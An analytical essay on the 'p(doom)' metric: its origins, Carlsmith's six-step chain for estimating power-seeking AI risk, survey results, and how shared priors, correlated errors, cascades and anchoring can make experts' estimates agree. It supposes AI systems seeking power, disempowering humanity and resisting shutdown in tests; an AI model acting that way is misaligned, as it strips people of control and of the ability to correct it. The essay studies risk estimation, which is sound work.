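The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" was by a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler. In May 2009 he was arguing on LessWrong with people who were gloomy about civilisation's prospects, and he wondered why p(doom) had "apparently been so consistently overestimated". He suggested that people who announce the end of the world may want attention or a heroic role, and observed that it has been wrongly predicted more often than anything else. Tyler was writing about doom of any kind, including climate change. In a 2010 comment that readers voted down, he advised anyone interested in p(doom) not to consult an organisation that wanted their money to help it save the world.

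How the term got from Tyler into general use is unclear. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in late 2021, in a series of written conversations with MIRI, and may have coined it independently. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that measured progress by how much people improved humanity's odds of survival. A LessWrong member later told him that this essay had made p(doom) a predictable next step. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reply that he had written about changes in the odds and had never tried to give an absolute number. The person who posted the exchange had assumed that Yudkowsky more or less invented the concept, and now attributes it to a culture that "puts probabilities on things".

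The term p(doom) reached the public in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, began to warn about AI's dangers. Reporters asked other prominent people for their p(doom), and in December *The New York Times* described it as a grim new metric in Silicon Valley. By 2024 an Australian rock band had named its record label after the term.

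A second wave began on 8 September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. News organisations explained the term to new readers, as Axios did in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. By October Harford was calling it "suddenly mainstream". Gowers had to discard a half-written post because the subject had become so prominent while he was writing. He also remarked that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years was not an extreme estimate.

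This history supports the claim that rationalists supplied the term and made it normal to ask the question. It is weaker evidence that they influenced people's answers, since the first person known to have used the term thought people's estimates were too high.

### How people arrive at a figure

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating a p(doom). Carlsmith (2021) made one of the most detailed attempts in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote at Open Philanthropy. He divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that all six claims are true.

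| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
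| Some of the systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. He was least sure how to think about the third claim. He expected that giving a system exactly the right aims would be very hard, but he also thought testing would expose many faults and developers would have reasons not to release a system they distrusted. For the fifth claim, he compared a trillion dollars of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas and noted that this is far short of the defeat of all humanity. People might still recover control after such a shock, though he thought the situation would look dire by then.

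Small changes at each step have a large effect on the result. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures raises the total from 5.1% to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%. Two people could therefore disagree only mildly about each claim and reach totals nearly seven times apart. The same increase has a larger effect on a lower figure. Raising the third claim from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, while raising the second from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth. In May 2022 Carlsmith reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, and modest increases at several steps could produce such a change.

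The method also has biases, several of which Carlsmith discusses. People are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so a longer chain tends to produce a lower total. Six steps at 80% give 26%, and ten steps at 80% give 11%. When estimating a later step, people may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier claims have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, the authorities have presumably mishandled several warnings, which should make the next failure seem more likely. A catastrophe could also happen in a way that doesn't fit the chain, so Carlsmith treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. An argument with fewer steps can make the estimate too high, because it can hide how many things need to go wrong.

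Carlsmith had another doubt, which bears on the shared-prior explanation. He discussed these questions mainly with friends and colleagues, most of whom were already worried about AI. He expected this to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct, and says he tried, hazily, to allow for it in his figures.

Some forecasters think a single figure for each step is misleading. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry to the Future Fund's competition, gave each step a range. Suppose there are two steps, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Their product could be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The average is 25%, but in three cases out of four the risk is below 10%. Bates applied this reasoning to AI, put the best estimate at about 1.6%, and said the risk was more likely than not to be under 3%. However, someone who has to state a single credence in the two-step example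 should still say 25%, because that figure weights every case, including the 81% one, by its probability. The approach is useful for showing how uncertain an estimate is, but it does not prove that the high estimates are wrong.

A chain of probabilities can also make a guess look rigorous. In 2025 a contributor to the EA Forum estimated the probability of eleven claims, each of which would rule out catastrophe if true, and got a p(doom) of 31%. The contributor then reduced this to 2.8% by multiplying it by three factors, for humanity's long history of surviving predicted dooms, the low estimates of superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) and the apparent calm of AI developers and governments. Bayes' theorem requires multiplying the odds rather than the probability, which would have given 3.8%, but this error matters much less than the choice of factors. The contributor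 had expected a figure between 1% and 5% before starting, and admitted that some of the inputs were based on "vibes".

Other people estimate the probability without breaking it into steps. Hinton, who gives 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess and reporting a "gut feeling", according to Axios. Carlsmith also had to judge each of his six claims by intuition and called his numbers unstable, so the two differ less than they appear to. But separate claims let a critic find the exact one they reject, while people who disagree about a gut feeling first have to work out what they disagree about.

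### What counts as doom, and by when?

People use p(doom) for several different outcomes. Some mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that leaves people alive. The choice of outcome can more than double one person's figure. In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at a little over 20%. He gave nearly 50% to the broader possibility that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and newspapers reported this higher figure.

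A disaster can be enormous without being existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a catastrophe, C, from the permanent loss of humanity's potential, E. The probability of both is P(C) × P(E | C), the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it leads to that permanent loss. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance and humanity would have an 80% chance of recovering from it, the result is 2%. People could also lose their power through slow changes in institutions, without a catastrophe, and anyone who counts that as doom has to add its probability.

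*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports estimates from 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Catastrophic harm meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, so someone could accept these estimates and still think extinction very unlikely. Assuming practical countermeasures, the experts still put five kinds of risk above 10%.

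A p(doom) also depends on its deadline. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to just under 10% over a decade and 53% over 75 years. People often give a figure without a date, or lose the date when they repeat it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade" and then restates it as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, only four years away.

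Many respondents may not adjust their answers much for the time limit. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% with or without the hundred-year limit, and the mean was only slightly higher without it, at 16.2% rather than 14.4%. The researchers may have expected nearly all the danger to come within those hundred years, or they may have been expressing a general level of concern that depended little on the time limit.

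A question's wording and answer format can also affect people's estimates. At a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience answered a version of the same question that included a note about "unimpeded" AI progress and a set of ranges to choose from. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. Most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend, but the changes to the question may have contributed.

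Finally, people attach different conditions to the number. Some estimate the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), while others also factor in the chance that nobody does. People also make different assumptions about whether governments will respond to the danger.

Two hypothetical researchers, Ruth and Karim, agree about everything. Both put the chance of superintelligence at 15% by 2036 and 60% by 2100. They see a 50% chance that governments will impose strict controls first. If superintelligence arrives, they put the chance that people permanently lose control of it at 50% without those controls and 10% with them. They expect one in three such losses to lead quickly to extinction, and they ignore every other danger from AI. Their shared beliefs give a different p(doom) for each version of the question.

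| Question | Ruth and Karim's answer |
|---|---|
| Will people lose control if superintelligence is built and governments do nothing? | 50% |
| Will they lose control if it is built, whatever governments do? | 30% |
| Will they lose control by 2100? | 18% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 6% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2036? | 1.5% |

If a journalist asks Ruth and Karim for their p(doom), Ruth may say 50% and Karim 6%, and the journalist will report a deep disagreement even though the two agree. It is just as easy to mistake matching numbers for agreement. One person may give 5% because they expect a treaty to stop a reckless race, and another because they think AI is harmless. Those two would probably vote differently on the treaty.

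### Should people give a number at all?

The ambiguity is the first of three reasons that Isaac King, a LessWrong contributor, gave in January 2024 for abandoning the term. His second was that it is a poor way to persuade the public. Campaigners had convinced people of the dangers of climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without first asking them to accept Bayesian probability. King argued that most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that when one is used to support a strange claim, they tend to reject both. His third reason was that some people in the community used a high figure to show that they belonged, while their opponents used the term to mock them. King still wanted people to use probabilities, but he thought they should describe the event precisely and get used to the practice on less controversial questions.

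One commenter replied that believing AI may well kill everyone marks a person as a member of the group far more clearly than using the term does. Dropping the term would leave the strange claim in place. But stating a number can still make matters worse if people adjust it to fit in, so King's last argument matters most for judging how independent practitioners' estimates are.

Yudkowsky dislikes the practice too. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates at parties for when advanced AI would arrive, and then they started trading p(doom) instead. He wants estimates that depend on what people do about the danger, and he points out that two people with the same number may have very different ideas of how the world works. He adds that most people lack the training in calibration to express such a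 number meaningfully.

He also doubts that the mind holds its intuitions as probabilities. He describes them as rough log-odds, a scale on which the step from 1% to 10% is as large as the step from 10% to 55%, and says he avoids forcing his own thoughts into probabilities. He thinks that in practice a p(doom) works like an astrological sign.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Other LessWrong members found this question hard to answer too. They asked which government would adopt the policy, why one policy should be enough, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 10% or to zero. One said it was perfectly reasonable to ask about the probability of an AI takeover, and crazy to discuss takeover without ever giving an estimate.

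Even a correct number can leave out what people most need to know. Harford retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to the form it would take. Much of that power went into laptops and game consoles. A government that knew the risk was 10% would still need to know whether to prepare for an engineered virus or an AI system that copies itself out of a laboratory.

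The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments using these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to act on. But governments have to set priorities, and they give little attention to risks such as alien invasion. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits and past impacts, but nobody has comparable data or theory for AI, whose effects depend on what companies and governments choose to do. Narayanan and Kapoor call the practice "pseudo-quantification" that makes speculation look respectable, and they prefer policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

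A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that strict limits on AI are unnecessary either. Carlsmith notes that people's actions often amount to bets about the future even when they make no explicit forecast. By that reasoning, a government that leaves AI alone is betting that the danger is small or that it can act later. Officials therefore need some judgement about the risk, but the published figures aren't reliable enough to settle whether a costly policy is worthwhile. On that narrower point, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument.

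The main defence of the number is that words are at least as vague. Carlsmith asked readers to hold his estimates lightly but thought they communicated more than a phrase such as "significant risk", which could mean 2% to one reader and 40% to another. The person who posted Yudkowsky's thread favours giving a range when someone isn't confident of a single figure. King's supporters can answer that a listener who hears "I'm worried about AI" can tell it is vague and will ask what the speaker means, but may never ask about "My p(doom) is 40%" because it sounds exact.

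A rough number can separate people who are very far apart. Liron Shapira, who asks guests on his programme *Doom Debates* for their figure, agrees that arguing over 30% versus 70% would waste time, but says that more than a third of his guests fall outside the range from 10% to 90% or reject the question. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball, one gave more than 90% and the other less than 0.1%, and Shapira thought this explained most of their disagreement about policy. The safety researcher Neel Nanda declines to give a figure. He says he isn't confident in any, and that asking for one off the cuff makes such figures seem more important than they are.

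People who state a p(doom) could meet much of King's criticism by saying which outcome they mean, by what date, and under what assumptions. That would not resolve Yudkowsky's worry that people choose a number for social reasons, or supply the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

### Why is the answer so often 10%?

People who have to turn a vague feeling into a percentage will probably choose a round one. Ten per cent is appealing because it is high enough to warrant action and low enough to sound moderate. Yudkowsky, Carlsmith and Hubinger have all used it as a lower limit. Yudkowsky told Egan that the risk was easily above 10%, Carlsmith's revised estimate was "more than 10%", and Hubinger used the same form in 2026. Hinton's range also starts at 10%, although he belongs to neither community.

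Language models also tend to give the same answer. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers were far more divided, with nine in ten answers between 0% and 70%. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, and that their developers' training choices also play a part. The result suggests that 10% has become a conventional answer in writing about AI, though it cannot show how any person arrived at that figure. The models' agreement could also create a feedback loop, because someone who asks a chatbot about the risk will hear a consensus that human experts don't share.

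Rounding adds little error to any single estimate. If a person's odds could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, an answer of 10% covers anything from about 1% to 53%, so the difference between 8% and 10% is trivial. Rounding matters more when people count how many estimates reach a threshold. A researcher who privately leans towards 7% may say 5% or 10%, and only the second answer counts them among practitioners who see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Several people who say "10%" may also seem to agree more closely than they do because they rounded to the same number. Interviewers could reduce both problems by asking for a range and a reason for each end of it.

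## How could shared priors make many estimates agree?

Rounding makes estimates look more alike than they are. People who start from the same assumptions can also reach matching estimates by reasoning carefully, without copying one another or saying anything they don't believe. An outsider should give their agreement less weight if they are likely to make the same mistakes.

### The same evidence, different priors

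In Bayes' theorem, a person multiplies their prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a safety test gives a result that is five times as probable if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 5. Someone with a 1% prior starts at odds of 1 to 99 and ends at 5 to 99, or about 5%. Someone with a 20% prior starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 5 to 4, or about 56%. Further independent results of the same strength would raise both figures.

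| Prior | After one result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 56% |
| 20% | 56% | 86% | 97% |

The person who starts at 1% needs three such results to reach the figure that the other person reaches after one.

Ten researchers who learned about AI from the same books might have priors between 15% and 25%. After one alarming result, their estimates would all be between about 47% and 63%. The same result would move ten researchers from another field, with priors between 0.5% and 2%, to between about 2% and 9%. Each group may conclude from its own agreement that any sensible person would give a similar answer, even though the gap between the groups, measured in odds, is unchanged.

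People can also inherit an interpretation of the evidence. If two researchers both start at 10%, but one thinks the test result has a likelihood ratio of 5 and the other thinks the ratio is 1.2, they end at 36% and 12%. A community could therefore raise its members' estimates without changing their priors, by teaching them to see certain results as ominous.

Priors matter less as strong evidence accumulates. After five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, even the person who started at 1% would be at 97%. Lasting disagreement among well-informed people therefore suggests that the evidence so far is weak or that they read it differently. In either case, inherited assumptions can still affect their estimates considerably.

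### How many opinions is a crowd worth?

Averaging several estimates usually works better than relying on one, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. But if everyone's estimate is too high for the same reason, the average is too high as well. The error correlation, r, measures how closely two people's errors are related. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.

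Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error has the same variance, v, which is the average squared error, and each pair of errors has the same correlation, r. To find the variance of the group's average, add the n individual variances, which come to nv, and the covariances between each person and every other, which come to n(n − 1)rv. Then divide by n². The result is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If m people made unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be v/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the real group:

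m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, compared dependent sources with an equivalent number of independent ones to show how little information a large set of dependent sources may provide. Fifty people whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3 count as about three independent people, since 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) is about 3.2. Adding more people hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

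| Error correlation | 10 people count as | 50 people | 1,000 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The limit exists because each person's error is partly their own and partly shared by everyone. The individual errors cancel out in a large crowd, but the shared error remains however many people join.

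Correlated errors make an average of p(doom) estimates much less reliable. Suppose fifty practitioners' estimates average 10% on the log-odds scale, and each person's odds are typically wrong by a factor of ten. If their errors were unrelated, the average odds would typically be wrong by a factor of only 1.4, a range of about 7% to 13%. With an error correlation of 0.3, the range would be about 3% to 29%. Surveying a million more people with the same error correlation would barely narrow that range.

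An outsider can add far more information than another member of the group. A fifty-first practitioner whose errors also had a correlation of 0.3 with everyone else's would raise the effective number of independent estimates by less than 0.003. An equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to the group's would raise it by one, provided their estimate received about a quarter of the total weight. In a simple average of all 51 estimates, most of that benefit would disappear.

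The formula applies to sceptics too. Ten sceptics who trained together and have an error correlation of 0.3 count as 2.7 independent people. If their errors are unrelated to those of the fifty worried practitioners, the ten sceptics deserve nearly as much weight as the fifty. Critics who discount the worried group because its members share a culture also have to ask whether the sceptics share one.

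Agreement is less valuable as evidence only when the estimates' errors are correlated. Good thermometers outside the same window agree because they all measure the same temperature. If the temperature's variance is nine times that of each thermometer's error, any two thermometers' readings will have a correlation of 0.9 even if their errors are independent. Well-informed people can likewise agree because they are all close to the truth.

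*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and up to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Broomell and Budescu conclude that consulting many experts often adds little, but these are correlations between judgements, which include any accuracy the experts share. A second near-perfect forecaster adds little because the first was already right, which is no reason to distrust either.

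Broomell and Budescu also modelled why experts agree. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of several cues, such as medical tests or market data, with some random error. Experts agree more when they weight the cues similarly, but the correlation between the cues is especially important. Suppose one AI researcher looks only at test scores and another only at reports of misbehaving systems. If the two cues have a correlation of 0.8, the researchers' judgements will too, apart from random error, even if the researchers have never met or read the same book. Their agreement would be misleading only if both cues were poor guides to the danger.

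### Counting one essay ten times

Ten people who give the same estimate may have only one piece of evidence between them. Suppose they and an outsider all start with a p(doom) of 5%. The ten then read the same essay and raise their estimates to 20%. Their odds have gone from 1:19 to 1:4, so they have treated the essay as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.75. The outsider, if they trust the ten's judgement, should count the essay once and also move to 20%.

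If the outsider instead treats each person's opinion as separate evidence, the outsider multiplies the odds by 4.75 for each one. Two opinions raise the estimate to 54%, and three raise it to 85%. After ten, the odds are about 300,000 to 1 in favour of catastrophe, or 99.9997%. The outsider is now almost certain of something that all ten readers think will probably not happen, because the outsider has counted the same essay ten times.

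The multiplication would be correct if the evidence were independent. Ten researchers might each run an unrelated experiment, get a result with a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and privately move from 5% to 20%. Someone who learned of all ten results should be nearly certain, even though no single researcher had grounds to go above 20%. Ten estimates of 20% can therefore justify either 20% or near-certainty, depending on what evidence each person saw.

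Most real groups share some evidence but not all of it. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies this problem. Suppose Nadia and Owen have both read the essay, and each has also run an experiment with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each now has a p(doom) of 33%. Counting the essay and each experiment once gives the correct combined estimate, 50%. Treating their two opinions as independent counts the essay twice and gives 83%, while averaging them counts only one of the experiments and gives 33%. To find the right answer, an outsider needs to know what Nadia and Owen have read and observed, not just their two p(doom)s.

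### How sensible people can ignore their own evidence

A group can also fail to use all its evidence even when nobody makes a mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes informational cascades, in which people who have seen what others did are best off copying them, whatever their own information suggests.

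Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one at a time, and each can see what the earlier ones chose. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A, whom we can call Maya, arrives first.

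Maya chooses A. Tom, who is next, has a hint for B but can tell from Maya's choice that hers was for A. The two hints cancel out, so he falls back on the 51% prior and chooses A. He would have chosen A with either hint, so Lena, who arrives after him, learns nothing from his choice. She is therefore in the same position as Tom and also chooses A, as does everyone after her. All hundred people choose A, although their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better.

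If Tom had followed his own hint, Lena would have known of two hints for B and one for A, and she and everyone after her would have chosen B. Banerjee calls the harm that Tom's choice does to the people behind him a "herd externality". Tom was trying to get a good dinner. He had no wish to conform, and nobody rewarded him for doing so.

Maya's place at the front was bad luck, but cascades are a problem even when people arrive in random order. If each hint is right 60% of the time, a line of a hundred people will settle on the better restaurant only about 63% of the time, hardly more often than one person with one hint. If they pooled their hints before choosing, they would be right about 98% of the time.

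Cascades are also fragile. Even after ninety people have gone to A, their agreement reflects only Maya's hint. If a newspaper then published a review in favour of B that was as reliable as one hint, the next person would be back at the 51% prior and would follow their own hint. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why a little new public information can suddenly reverse a fad. If practitioners' high estimates came mainly from a cascade, one good argument or experiment could change many of them at once, whereas estimates based on many separate observations should be harder to shift.

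A researcher who doubts the case for alarm might join a safety team because several capable colleagues have, without knowing that those colleagues also had doubts and were following others. How often practitioners defer in this way is an empirical question, but the example shows that it can happen even in a community of good reasoners.

Stating a probability can help, because others can infer more from it than from a choice. If hints are right 60% of the time, Tom would say there was a 51% chance that A was better, whereas he would have said 70% if his hint had favoured A. Lena could work out his hint from his answer, and the cascade would never start. If Tom rounded both answers to "probably A", Lena would again learn nothing about his hint. Stating a p(doom) may therefore protect the community from some herding, provided people give precise figures and explain them.

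Banerjee's model also suggests a remedy. People who don't yet know their places in the line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. An organisation that wanted to know its staff's p(doom) could similarly collect the estimates privately before anyone discussed them.

### Anchoring on a published figure

A number can influence people's estimates even when they know it is irrelevant. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people start from the number they were shown and adjust too little.

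Anyone who thinks about AI risk today is likely to have seen someone else's p(doom). Suppose three people would have said 1%, 5% and 30% on their own, but each first sees a published figure of 10% and moves halfway towards it on the log-odds scale. They now say about 3%, 7% and 18%. If the published figure had been 1%, they would have said about 1%, 2% and 6%. In both cases the published figure draws their answers towards it and closer together, which is how correlated errors arise.

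Moving towards someone else's estimate is sensible if that person knows something useful. It becomes anchoring when people move further than the information justifies, as they did with the random number from the wheel. A published p(doom) is more informative than a random number but less informative than a measurement, so it is hard to say how far people should move towards it. People can also anchor on a figure without feeling loyal to the community it came from. An engineer who dislikes effective altruists may still start from a figure that one of them made popular.

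### What happens when groups share their estimates?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people become more accurate when they see one another's estimates. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve. The students answered six factual questions five times each, including how many murders the Swiss authorities recorded in 2006 and how long Switzerland's border with Italy is. Between rounds, some saw the average of their group's answers, some saw every answer, and others saw none. The researchers paid them for accuracy but not for agreeing with one another.

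The students who saw other people's answers converged, but the group's overall estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the slight improvement to a quirk of the questions. Most students guessed too low, but a few very high guesses raised the averages they saw, so the groups drifted upwards towards the truth. The correct answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, yet the students became more confident.

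The psychologist Simon Farrell analysed the same data and pointed out that individual students had become more accurate. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed, but argued that the group's answers could still have become a worse guide for outsiders. They relied on the identity that the individuals' average squared error equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of their answers.

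A small example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the true answer is 10 and two people guess 4 and 12. Their average is 8, so the group's squared error is 4. The variance of the guesses is 16, and the average individual squared error is 20. They then compare answers and change them to 7 and 9. The average is still 8 and the group's squared error is still 4, but the variance has fallen to 1 and the average individual squared error to 5. Each person is now closer to the true answer, but their range no longer includes it. A government that consulted them after their conversation would see two experts in close agreement and could easily rule out 10.

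Becker, Brackbill and Centola got a more hopeful result in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and gave them tasks such as estimating the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar. Some people worked alone. Others belonged to networks of forty, where they saw their neighbours' average answer and could revise their own twice. In half the networks everyone had the same number of neighbours, and in each of the others one person had far more than the rest.

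In the networks with equal connections, the spread of answers fell by 43%, the average individual error fell by 23%, and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. Accuracy probably improved because people whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, and so gradually pulled the others towards the truth. In the networks with one dominant person, the group moved towards that person's answer and became more or less accurate depending on how good that answer was. When Becker later tried a similar experiment with financial forecasts, individuals still improved, but the groups only converged on their original average.

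Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile such results by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the best distribution of influence depended on people's first guesses. Groups in which some people had more influence tended to do better when a few guesses were enormously high, because an equal average gives those guesses too much weight. Equal influence worked better when the guesses were more evenly spread. The effect of social influence also varies between questions. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, which covers nearly 2,000 participants, it led to herding and worse group performance only in some cases.

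None of these results transfers directly to p(doom). The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could see whether a group had converged on the truth or on a mistake. Lorenz and colleagues avoided questions without known answers because herding on such questions is hard to tell from learning. They suspected that herding would be stronger there. The benefit that Becker, Brackbill and Centola found depended on accurate people holding firm. Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky have both held firm on AI risk for years, but their views conflict, so at least one of them is inaccurate.

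The participants were also strangers who exchanged numbers for a few minutes, and their first answers were independent. Practitioners have been exchanging arguments for two decades, so researchers can no longer collect estimates from before the conversation began. Practitioners also have friends, employers and reputations to consider. Some have far larger audiences than others, which makes the field more like the networks with a dominant person. But people in the field can also explain why they disagree, and a minority view may survive better with a good explanation than as a number alone.

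Unlike guesses about sweets, forecasts of disaster can change the outcome. Lorenz and colleagues note that a pessimistic climate prediction may do this by leading governments to act. If high p(doom)s persuaded governments to prevent a catastrophe, people might later regard the estimates as a shared error, even if they had been reasonable at the time.

### How could researchers measure the error correlation?

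A list of p(doom) estimates cannot show how correlated the practitioners' errors are. If fifty practitioners all say about 10%, their errors may be small and unrelated, or they may share one large error. A shared error shifts all their answers together and leaves the spread unchanged. To tell these cases apart, researchers need forecasts on many questions whose answers will become known.

Researchers could ask several hundred practitioners to forecast a hundred AI developments over the next two years, such as scores on new tests, the number of serious incidents and the dates of major releases. Participants would answer privately, before seeing other people's forecasts, and report any contact with the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers could calculate each participant's errors and compare them for every pair of participants.

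Some errors would be common to everyone because events surprised the whole field. The useful comparison is between pairs with different ties, and these invented results show how it could separate three possibilities:

| Average error correlation | The community shares extra errors | The whole field shares errors | Each group has its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people with community ties | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
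| Two people without them | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| One of each | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the right-hand column, outsiders agree with one another for their own reasons, so their low estimates would need the same discount as the community's high ones. The results would show how much opinions overlap but not why. Determining whether the community changed its members' estimates or attracted people who already held them would also require forecasts from before they joined.

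The usual correlation coefficient compares each person's errors with that person's own average error, so it can miss a large bias that two people share. If both overestimated the speed of AI progress by about the same amount every time, the coefficient could be close to zero. Researchers should therefore report each group's average error as well. They would also need varied questions, because a hundred forecasts about the same new model might all go wrong for one reason and would then provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

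Other data could help explain why estimates agree. To measure anchoring, researchers could show a published p(doom) to a random half of the participants before asking everyone for their own. They could also ask which essays and experiments had most influenced each person, and then count shared evidence only once. Separate probabilities for the steps in Carlsmith's argument would show whether people agreed on each step or only on the final figure.

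Like forecasting skill, a correlation between forecasters' errors on short-range questions may not carry over to p(doom). People can make unrelated errors about AI systems' test scores next year and still share a mistaken assumption about whether a superintelligent system would seek power. Forecasts closer to the disputed steps would be more informative, such as whether new systems will resist shutdown in tests or whether developers will delay a release after a failed safety test.

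## Do members of these communities give higher estimates than other experts?

In existing surveys, people recruited through the rationalist and effective altruist network give much higher estimates of catastrophic risk than AI researchers in general. In the one tournament that included both AI experts and superforecasters, the AI experts gave higher estimates. Existing surveys cannot measure how closely practitioners' errors are correlated.

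| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working on long-term AI risk | 2021 | The future is drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what people intended | 30% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
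| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

These medians are for different outcomes, so they cannot be ranked exactly. How the organisers found their respondents matters at least as much as the wording.

### People who work on AI safety

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 of them replied. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university institutes passed the questions on to their colleagues. The 30% in the table is the median answer to one of the questions. Many people in this network already held high estimates more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so those estimates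 cannot have been a response to the systems that alarmed the public in 2023.

The most recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer, 5%, equalled the median among AI researchers in 2023.

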